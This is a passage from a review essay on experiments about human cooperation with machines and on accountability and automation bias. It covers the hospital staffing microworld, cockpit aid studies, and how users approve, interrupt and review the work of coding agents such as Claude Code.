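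To test how knowing a partner's identity affects cooperation, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and told them, sometimes falsely, whether their partner was a person or a bot. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Secrecy may therefore produce more cooperation, but a hospital could hardly base its staffing on misleading a coordinator about whether a person or a machine runs the neighboring ward.

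### Exploiting a cooperative machine

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it not to cooperate, or because they expect it to cooperate and see a chance to profit. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues published an experiment that distinguished these explanations by also asking participants in the United States what they expected their partner to do. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiment in Japan for *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) and compared the 600 new participants with 604 from the American study.

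Each person played a single game, either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In the trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing, which lowers the total from 140 to 100.

American participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they cooperated with it less. They felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine. Distrust can't explain the lower cooperation, since they thought the machine would cooperate. Trusting it more might even have made exploiting it more tempting.

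Japanese participants cooperated with machines as much as with people, and felt much the same about exploiting either. Karpus and colleagues had predicted that people in Japan would also exploit machines, though possibly less than Americans would. One suggestion is that traditions in which objects can have souls make people in Japan more considerate towards machines, but surveys of attitudes to robots have had mixed results. An experiment in only two countries can't separate the effect of such traditions from the effects of the many other differences between them. Karpus and colleagues also collected the Japanese data after the American study.

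Li and colleagues' participants in China returned a program's cooperation, as Americans had done in Chiou's experiments. This does not settle whether people treat programs as well as they treat other people, because someone can share more with a generous program than with a stingy one and still treat both worse than they would treat a person.

Karpus and colleagues are concerned with machines that serve someone else. Exploiting such a machine can harm the people it serves, even though taking points from a machine can seem harmless. For example, if a cyclist pushes ahead of an automated car because the car is sure to brake, the passengers arrive late.

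### Language models as partners

S# could only send messages from a fixed list, whereas a language model can discuss the game in ordinary sentences. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested whether this helps cooperation. At two British universities, 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or with other participants. Those who played with GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI. Some participants could chat before every round, some only before the first round of each game, and some not at all.

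| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which both sides cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 45.3% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 72 | 81.2% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 83.2% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 69.0% |

Participants cooperated with the AI 49% of the time without chat and 84% of the time with one conversation per game. Talking before every round raised this by less than one more percentage point. The AI cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, with or without chat, so the increase in first-round cooperation came from the participants.

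In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. Anwar and Georgalos found that the AI's play most resembled tit for tat. Against that strategy, a participant who always cooperates can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. One who always defects can expect 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, or 105 in total, while the machine's total falls from 150 to 68. Exploiting a cooperative machine benefits the participant in the one-off trust game, but it leaves both sides worse off in this repeated game.

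Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of participants who could not chat followed a strategy of always defecting, while almost none of those who could chat did. Some people may have learned from experience, since mutual cooperation without chat rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person when they could chat before every round. This difference was only marginally significant, and in the last three games it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The 14-point gap in the table is larger because it also includes the partner's behaviour, and the AI was more dependable than a human partner. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first. Participants usually kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

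People also appeared to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. The most common strategy was tit for tat against another person (40%) and unconditional cooperation against the AI (also 40%). But a participant whose partner never defects has no occasion to retaliate, so the data can't clearly distinguish people who would always cooperate from those who would have retaliated. More people might have appeared to cooperate unconditionally with the AI partly because it gave them so little reason to punish it.

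Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people show no "machine penalty", meaning reduced cooperation with machines, once they can communicate. Their design supports this for people who chat before every round, but it had no pairs of people who could not chat, so it cannot show how the 49% rate without chat compares with the rate between people in the same game. The groups also took part in different places, the two that chatted with the AI at Lancaster and the other two at Birmingham. Participants had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but 40 seconds with a person, to allow for the AI's slower replies. These differences are unlikely to account for the 35-point effect of chat, but they could account for an 8-point difference between partners.

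Anwar and Georgalos review other recent experiments, including several from 2025 in which people cooperated less when they knew their partner was an AI. In another from that year, communication increased cooperation with language models even in single-round games. Messages therefore seem to help in both short and long relationships, but the partner's identity still matters in some settings.

### The missing comparison with control

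All these experiments compare one form of cooperation with another, or a machine with a person. None includes a condition in which participants could give the machine orders. The same is true of *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which put one person in a team with five language-model agents. Across two small trials with 16 participants, it found that changing how team members communicated affected how often they negotiated and how well the team performed, but it did not test a change in who was in charge.

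The hospital studies had no group barred from sharing staff. Chiou instead calculated that a fast and lucky scheduler could treat 37 patients without sharing, 21 at the participant's hospital and 16 at the program's. The average pair treated about 33 with negotiated exchange and 36 with reciprocal exchange. These lower totals do not show that sharing did harm, because real participants were slower than the hypothetical scheduler. The experiments show the benefit of a more cooperative program over a less cooperative one, but not whether sharing was better than working alone.

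A direct test could add two groups to the hospital task. In one, the participant would move staff between both hospitals without asking anyone. In the other, the program would allocate all the staff and the participant could override it. Either group might treat more than 36 patients, since six nurses could treat up to 48 in eight minutes if they were never idle. A participant in charge of both hospitals would not have to get the program to lend a nurse, but she would have to watch two waiting rooms, and participants watching only one already overlooked the chance to ask for help. A program in charge would not have trouble watching both, but the participant supervising it might stop checking its decisions, as many of Skitka's participants did with their cockpit aid.

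The experimenter would also have to decide whether to reward the participant for her own points or for the total for both sides. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, a participant who could command the machine and was rewarded for her own points would do best to make it cooperate and defect herself. She would earn 37 points a round instead of the 30 from mutual cooperation, but the total would fall from 60 to 37. If she were rewarded for the total, she would do best to cooperate too. Giving a person control could therefore look better or worse than cooperation depending on how she is rewarded, so an experiment would need to vary her authority and her reward independently to separate their effects.

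## Experiments on accountability

Telling participants that they will have to explain their behaviour can change it, even when their authority and pay stay the same. They may think harder, but they may also look for the choice that is easiest to defend. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on accountability, most of them without machines. The few that involve automation suggest that accountable people sometimes catch more of a system's errors. But holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect, and in the hospital microworld, accountable participants gave away more staff without clearly raising the total number of patients treated.

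### When accountability helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how accountability changes people's judgements and choices. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, accountability helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know what their audience thought. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience and must not feel pressed to justify something they have already said or done. He said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

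Suppose the coordinator's manager tells her in the morning that a scheduler from another city will ask how she decided which nurses to lend. She does not know whether the visitor favours lending, so she has to prepare for objections from either side. If the manager rings at six in the evening, furious about a full waiting room, she has already made her decisions and knows what he thinks of them. It is too late to improve them, so she can only defend them or agree with him.

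*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) explains this by assuming that people avoid unnecessary mental effort. If they know what the audience wants to hear, the easiest response is to adopt its view. If they don't know, they have to anticipate criticism, which makes them consider the question from several sides. Once they have committed themselves to a position, they put most of their effort into justifying it.

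To test this, the researchers asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants were told that their answers would be confidential. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them believed this person was liberal, some believed the person was conservative, and the rest knew nothing about the person's views. Some participants in the study wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others did so afterwards.

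The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity. Writing only that killing is always wrong earned a low score, weighing the crime against the risk of executing an innocent person earned a higher one, and explaining when one consideration should outweigh the other raised the score further. The results supported all three predictions: people moved towards the audience's views when they knew them, thought in more complex ways when they did not know them and had not yet taken a position, and defended positions they had already taken.

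However, complex thinking is not necessarily accurate, and opinions about capital punishment can't be checked for accuracy. A coordinator could list six considerations for and against lending a nurse and still make the wrong choice. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments on tasks where accuracy can be measured, with mixed results. Accountability made some people's probability estimates better calibrated and led some to take contrary evidence more seriously. In other experiments, it made people more easily distracted by nearly useless information, or more averse to risk. Accountability could therefore lead an operator with a crowded screen to study more of the information on it but make a worse decision.

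Commitment to an earlier decision is a particular problem with automation, because an operator who leaves a system running has made a choice that she may have to defend. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Similarly, a coordinator who has let a program assign staff all morning may find it harder to switch it off at noon if she expects her manager to ask why she did not do so at nine.

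Wilkins points out that people at work usually know what their audience wants, since voters and managers tend to make their wishes clear. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports an experiment in which the staff of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led managers to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. If the hospital's director has just bought the staffing program and praises it at every meeting, accountability to the director may make the coordinator less willing to overrule the program.

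### Answering for the method or the result

Under process accountability, the coordinator answers to a manager for how she reached a decision, such as whether she checked the patient list before lending a nurse. Under outcome accountability, she answers for the result, such as whether patients had to wait.

Experiments have mostly favoured process accountability over outcome accountability, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). It cites studies in which process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly and estimate probabilities better, and made them less likely to put more money into a project just because they had already spent money on it. One explanation is that people under outcome accountability become too anxious to think flexibly, while those who answer for their method know they will be safe if it was sound.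 Another is that outcome accountability gives people no guidance on how to get good results.

Luck also makes it hard to judge coordinators by outcomes. Suppose a hospital's coordinators make the right decision 90% of the time if they check the program's advice and 80% of the time if they do not. In 100 decisions by each group, those who checked would fail about 10 times and those who did not about 20 times. If a manager punished every failure, about a third of the punishments would fall on coordinators who had checked, while about 80% of the unchecked decisions would go unpunished. Managers could tell the two groups apart over many decisions, but they seldom wait that long after something has gone badly wrong.

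People can also manipulate a measure of results. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing shipment dates and prepaying for services, at a cost to the company. A coordinator judged by the share of her overrides that turn out well could raise that share by overruling the program only in the easiest cases.

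Outcome accountability also has some experimental support. Patil and colleagues cite de Langhe and others, who found in 2011 that it lowered performance on simple analytical tasks but raised it on tasks that people had to judge as a whole. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a formula the experimenters gave them, and tried to outperform it. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. But setting a formula aside improves a decision only if the judgement that replaces it is more accurate. An operator who rejects a good system's advice because she feels pressure to excel also shows ingenuity in this sense, but human factors researchers would call it disuse.

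Patil and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the evidence for process accountability. The first is that participants in most of these experiments did not know which methods their evaluators considered good, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody, as people do when they don't know their audience's views. Organisations usually tell people which methods they approve of, so employees may conform even if the approved method is poor. For example, many hospitals would write down a procedure for using a staffing program. If the procedure is to follow the program unless an alarm sounds, a coordinator who has to account for her method can fully defend following bad advice by citing the procedure.

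The second weakness is that the two kinds of accountability also conveyed different attitudes towards participants. Those who answered for their method usually expected an interview, which may have made them feel the researchers valued their contribution. Those who answered for results often got only a bonus, or a chance to explain why they had succeeded or failed. Small differences in wording can have a similar effect, for example if an experimenter asks people to explain a conclusion in one condition and requires them to justify it in another. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from treating participants more politely.

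An organization can hold people accountable for both their results and how they achieve them. Tetlock and Mellers describe financial firms that reward traders for their profits but limit the risks they may take, and can dismiss a trader who makes a large profit by breaking the limits. A hospital could similarly require the coordinator to check certain loans, let her decide whether to check the others, and review her results over several months.

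### Fewer errors or more suspicion?

Accountable operators may make fewer commission errors without being better at recognising bad advice. Tetlock and Mellers make this point about intelligence analysts who must decide whether a country is building nuclear weapons. Some of the evidence is ambiguous, so analysts will make mistakes however much pressure they are under. Analysts who read the evidence equally well can still make different mistakes, because some will accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss and others will not. Accountability may change how much evidence analysts demand without changing how well they interpret it.

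The same thing can happen with a system's advice. In this invented example, a program makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and the operator follows or rejects each one.

| Operator | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Accountable and more suspicious | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Accountable and better at recognising errors | 3 | 5 | 8 |

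Accountability reduces commission errors from 10 to 3 in both of the lower rows, so an experimenter who counted only those errors would report the same improvement in both. But the suspicious operator makes almost twice as many errors in total as she did before. Her suspicion reduces harm overall only if following wrong advice does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That is true in some jobs, but an experiment has to measure both kinds of error to show whether the operator's suspicion helps.

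### Accountable pilots and students

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied whether accountability would reduce automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) covered two groups of participants and described a benefit among those who perceived themselves as accountable. Wilkins cites a further study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability reduced both omission and commission errors and improved performance when people supervised automation.

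Wilkins also has a reservation about the earlier experiments because the researcher was in the room and acted as an authority figure. People tend to comply with authority, so participants may have checked more because the researcher was watching. Operators seldom work with a superior beside them all day, so an effect that depends on one would be of limited use.

The results with professional pilots are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had checked it more.

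This second finding is only a correlation, because the experimenters assigned the pilots' instructions but not how accountable they felt. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check her instruments, without either causing the other. The influence could also run the other way, since a pilot who has just checked everything may readily say that she felt accountable. The researchers also made this comparison only after the planned one had failed, and trying enough comparisons after the fact will probably turn up a difference somewhere.

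Pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instructions add little. An airline pilot answers to her employer and her passengers, and she would be in the aircraft if it crashed. Students are not used to being accountable in this way, so a promised interview could matter more to them. This would explain why the results differ, but so would the simpler possibility that the instructions do not work on pilots. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the instructions made any pilots feel more accountable, and whether those pilots then checked more.

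Making people feel accountable may also have drawbacks that error counts don't measure. Hall (2015) cites research linking accountability to job satisfaction but also to tension at work, and a suggestion that too much or too little accountability can do harm.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) examined accountability in combat rather than in the cockpit. Fifty-two students searched a display in a simulated task with the help of an automated aid. The researchers varied whether the aid was right 60% or 80% of the time and whether the students were accountable. They were interested in errors like firing on one's own side, which can happen when a soldier accepts a wrong identification. Wilkins counts this experiment, too, as evidence that accountability improves performance and reduces errors.

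Checking can prevent more errors when the aid is less reliable. An operator who follows an aid without checking will be wrong 40 times in 100 if the aid is 60% reliable and 20 times in 100 if it is 80% reliable. Accountability that makes her check everything can therefore prevent twice as many errors with the worse aid in the same amount of time. If an aid fails only once in a thousand times, an accountable operator would have to check a thousand recommendations to prevent one error, and the checking might keep her from more useful work.

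Telling people that they are responsible for a decision may not be enough to make them check a system more carefully. In one experiment, participants chose job applicants with the help of a computer system. Some read about errors the system could make, some read about their own responsibility for the decision, and others read only general information. Those who read about errors checked the system's information more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not. This fits the distinction between responsibility and accountability, since reminding people of their duties does not mean that anyone will ask them to explain their decisions. Information about errors is also more practical because it gives people some idea of what to look for.

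### A second crew member

Skitka's NASA report describes an experiment on whether having a colleague helps. A second person might notice what the first misses, and people sometimes perform better when others are present. But people also tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

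Skitka recruited 144 students for her own experiment; 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They did the same cockpit tasks as in her earlier experiment, and the automated aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot had to help watch for events and solve two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

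Skitka also varied the instructions. One group was told that it could check the aid's directives against the other instruments, and another that it had to. A third group was told that people tend to rely too much on such aids and that this leads to omission and commission errors, and learned how to avoid these errors. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people watched independently and each missed 31%, both would miss an event only about 10% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six. The actual pairs missed far more. The co-pilots may have been busy with their multiplication, or each person may have relied on the other to watch.

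The instructions did not reduce omission errors, and the word "Verify" affected neither kind of error. Commission errors did depend on training. Participants who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives out of six, compared with 3.31 for those who had to verify and 3.84 for those who could verify but did not have to. Skitka reports that the first group did better than both others. The figures support this for the third group, but scores varied so much within groups that chance could plausibly explain the gap between 2.59 and 3.31. Skitka's results also cover only omission and commission errors, so the training may have made participants more suspicious of the aid in general without helping them recognise its errors.

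The two crew members did not have to justify anything to each other, and neither could reward or punish the other. The experiment therefore tested the effect of having another person present, not the effect of being accountable to a colleague. To test accountability, an experimenter could have the co-pilot question the pilot after each flight, or let each of them take away part of the other's bonus for missing an event.

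Holding both people accountable would not necessarily solve the problem. Take the earlier example in which the coordinator expects to lose 1.2 if she follows the program unchecked and 1 if she checks, so that she checks. Now suppose a colleague could make the same check, and that both suffer the full loss if neither does. If the colleague checks with probability q, the coordinator's expected loss from not checking falls to

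1.2 × (1 − q)

This is less than 1 as soon as q exceeds one sixth. If neither knows what the other will do, they can settle into a pattern in which each checks one time in six. The probability that at least one of them checks is then

1 − (5/6)² ≈ 0.31

A single coordinator would have checked every time. The result is even worse if the manager divides the blame between the two coordinators. Half of the expected loss of 1.2 came from blame, so halving the blame reduces the loss to 0.9, and neither coordinator has a reason to check even if she expects the other not to. Adding an accountable person does not by itself add a check, although real colleagues can talk to each other, and many would check out of concern for patients. The remedy is to agree in advance who will check and to hold that person accountable for it.

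### An interview about lending staff

In the cockpit and combat experiments, participants could overrule the automation, and researchers judged them by the errors they caught. Wilkins instead used the hospital microworld, an example of lateral control, with a program that gave staff much as participants did. The main trial lasted 16 minutes, and the rush moved from one hospital to the other every four minutes.

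During their training, half of the participants read that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The others were told that a hard drive had failed and the computer was not recording data. An unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make this believable. The researcher posed as an assistant who knew little about the study, so that nobody in the room would seem to have authority. The procedure ended with questionnaires, and the interview never took place.

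Wilkins analysed 20 participants in each group.

| Average per participant | Expected an interview | Believed nothing was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the program | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated at own hospital | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated at the program's hospital | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated at both | 137.55 | 135.8 |
| Felt prepared to justify decisions (out of 7) | 5.55 | 5.95 |

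Participants who expected an interview gave away about 50% more staff. As a result, the program's hospital treated more patients and their own treated fewer. All three differences were statistically significant, but the increase of 1.75 patients in the joint total was not. With groups this small, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about two patients to a gain of about five (4%), so it is unclear whether accountability improved the joint result.

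Wilkins compared the groups on 11 measures, including six ratings of workload. With that many comparisons, one or two can look significant by chance. Under a strict correction for this, the differences in staff given and in the participants' own scores remain significant, but the difference in the program's score does not. That score depends largely on how many staff the program receives, though, so the rise is probably real.

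The two groups seem to have differed more in what they tried to achieve than in how hard they tried. Wilkins interprets the extra giving as greater engagement with the system as a whole, but participants who believed that nothing was recorded treated more patients at their own hospital. Their scores were also closely bunched, as one would expect if nearly all of them were working hard at the same thing. Wilkins acknowledges that a game with visible scores may have motivated them.

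The cover story makes the cause uncertain. One group expected an interview and knew the computer was recording its decisions, while the other expected neither. People may become more generous just because their decisions are recorded, even if nobody asks about them. A third group with working equipment and no interview would have separated the effect of being recorded from that of having to explain. This would be useful in practice, since most workplace systems already keep logs and interviews take staff time.

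Wilkins had predicted that participants who expected an interview would feel more prepared to justify their decisions, but in the questionnaire they reported feeling slightly less prepared, and the difference was not significant. He suggests that the prospect of an interview may have shaken their confidence, while those who did not expect one could claim whatever they liked because no data would contradict them. The experiment has no direct measurement showing that the promised interview made anyone feel more accountable, and only the change in behaviour suggests that it did.

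The interview appeared to meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for better thinking. Participants learned about it before they made any decisions, did not know the expert's views, and expected questions about their strategies. Wilkins took care not to hint at how anyone should play, but participants may have guessed the expert's views from the task itself. In a game with two hospitals and a button for giving staff away, many people would assume that an expert wants to see cooperation. If so, they adopted the expert's presumed opinion, as Tetlock and colleagues predict when people know their audience's views.

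The timing of staff transfers would help to distinguish better thinking from conformity. A participant who had thought about the joint result would give staff during her own quiet period and keep them during her rush, while one who wanted to look cooperative might give at any time. Wilkins reports only the total given. A larger total does not imply better decisions, because participants in Chiou's experiments with the same kind of exchange often gave staff away during their own rush.

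*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), the journal version of the experiment, reports the same pattern and also finds that accountable participants took longer to make decisions. Wilkins had listed the lack of a measure of speed as a limitation of his thesis, because slower decisions could also explain the lower scores. Treating three fewer patients out of about 83 corresponds to losing roughly 35 seconds of a 16-minute trial, so small delays could account for the whole difference. Accountable participants may therefore have treated fewer patients because they gave away staff, because they hesitated, or both. León and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than the thesis, that accountability can influence how people exchange resources with a machine they do not control.

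If hesitation is the cause, how much it matters depends on the job. A coordinator who spends an extra 20 seconds on a loan that lasts all afternoon loses very little, but an operator who has two seconds to take over from a failing system does not have time to compose an explanation first.

### From students to professionals

Wilkins's experiment took about 45 minutes, and he notes that nobody has studied how long the effect of accountability lasts. A coordinator who expects questions on her first day may stop expecting them after a month without any. Managers might have to hold occasional interviews to maintain the expectation, but after several of them the coordinator would know which answers the interviewer prefers.

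*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. About 83% of the psychological research on accountability took place in laboratories, and 73% used students, mostly on unrealistic tasks. Accountable Governance, a research project on public accountability, describes one exception, an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Among the regulators, accountability appeared to improve decision times and recall of information, and to prevent recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one learned last.

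An operator with recency bias would lose trust in a good system because of a recent failure, or regain trust in a bad one after an hour without failures. If accountability prevents this bias in operators as well, it could help them calibrate their trust even where it does not make them check more. But the regulators were judging a case and were not supervising a machine at the same time.

Accountable Governance also describes research on people who answer to several authorities at once and often have to put one ahead of the others, a common situation for operators. The coordinator's manager may want her to follow the program, the ward sisters may want her to keep every nurse, and staff at the neighbouring hospital may remember each refusal. Wilkins's participants expected only one interviewer, so they did not have to choose between authorities.

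## Observation of operators at work

Experiments on trust and accountability usually end within a few hours, but an operator may use the same system at work for years. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and running software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Over years of use, operators can learn where a system fails, change its settings or stop reading its messages, and employers can reorganise the work around it. Researchers who observe operators at work can study whether experienced operators check less or check differently. They can also see how people make decisions when a machine can expose their mistakes, or when an official recommendation can excuse them.

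### Fighter pilots and automatic rescue

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides cleared for release in 2017, engineers were developing the system by 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted it although it could save their lives. The slides list four confirmed saves and what helped pilots trust the system: extensive interviews and surveys, visibility, a transparent design and repeated revisions.

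In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report on the first year of a study in which they interviewed F-16 pilots about the system. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base described a plan to follow pilots for four years to see how their trust developed and record their concerns and experiences.

A study of this length can examine trust in a system that almost never acts. Most pilots will never need rescuing, so they learn about the system's successes mainly from other people, but any of them could experience a false activation during a deliberate low pass. Pilots may therefore have more first-hand evidence of the system's faults than of its benefits, which would help explain their early resistance. Dairy plant operators did not have this problem because they could watch their automatic pump succeed or fail throughout a trial.

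Interviews cannot show whether pilots who trust the system watch the ground less, but flight records from similar missions before and after its installation could. The history also cannot show which measure persuaded pilots to trust the system, because the Air Force consulted them, revised the design and publicised the system during the same long programme. The four saves alone might have persuaded them.

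### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Claude Code can edit files and run commands on its user's computer. In early 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action. Users could instead turn on full auto-approval, which let the agent work without asking, and interrupt it if they saw a problem. In Billings's terms, the first arrangement is management by consent and the second is management by exception.

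Experienced users rely more on management by exception. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that the interruptions indicate some active monitoring and that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight.

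More interruptions do not necessarily mean more intervention, because a user who approves each action can also intervene by refusing one. Suppose she refuses 3% of requests, each independently of the others. She then refuses at least one request in about 6% of turns if each turn contains two requests, and in about 26% if each contains ten. If she switches to auto-approval and interrupts 9% of turns, she intervenes more often than before in the first case and much less often in the second.

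Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Claude classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking its classifications against the underlying sessions.

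The effect of experience is hard to separate from the traits of the people who gain it. The figures on auto-approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published them in February had averaged about five a day. These people may have trusted the agent from the start, while more sceptical users left. The product also improved between their tenth and 750th sessions, so approving more may have been a correct response to a better system. Comparing each person's early and late sessions with each other and with newcomers' sessions from the same months would help separate these explanations.

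Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so the decline does not imply that the staff became careless.

The longer an agent works alone, the harder it is for users to notice problems in time, and a user who has stepped away can't interrupt it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from about 25 minutes the previous autumn. When Anthropic examined actions by agents that its customers had built, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so users could often correct a mistake later, though not always before it had caused trouble.

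Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but a user who waits for its questions will miss the mistakes it makes with confidence. These are omission errors, like those of the participants who relied on Skitka's cockpit aid to alert them to every event.

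### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions but rejected 39% of its plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

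Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate can't show whether users are acting by reflex or with good judgement. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command and one who catches none may differ in approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

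The rejected plans are more informative because they show that users do not approve everything the agent proposes. A plan lets users make one decision about a whole task, described in words they can follow, before the agent has done much work, whereas a request to run a command interrupts them in the middle of something else and may be the fiftieth that day. However, users can also reject a competent plan because they wanted something different, so the 39% does not measure how many errors they found.

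Anthropic published these figures when it announced that an automated check would replace most of the requests by default, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human approval. The number of users who turned the requests off to avoid the interruptions is harder to dismiss. Participants in experiments seldom have that option.

### Reviewing code written by AI

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before adding them to the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

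By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests had increased 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
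|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing, even though they reviewed a smaller percentage of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before the goal, there were about 310 by the end. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310, an increase of two thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

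Reviewers may have checked a smaller share of the work because they had come to trust AI, or because they ran out of time. He and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. If reviewers had trusted AI more than they trusted their colleagues, we would expect them to approve its code with less scrutiny.

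This comparison has weaknesses. Labelled changes may be safer or more complicated than unlabelled ones of the same length, and few unlabelled pull requests were left to compare by the end. Late in the period, management also started sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so the company's decision caused some of the decline in human review, regardless of what individual reviewers thought of the code.

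It isn't clear whether the missing reviews did any harm. Pull requests that undid earlier ones made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the code. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that such measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Developers undo a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, which may have happened less often because fewer people were reading the code.

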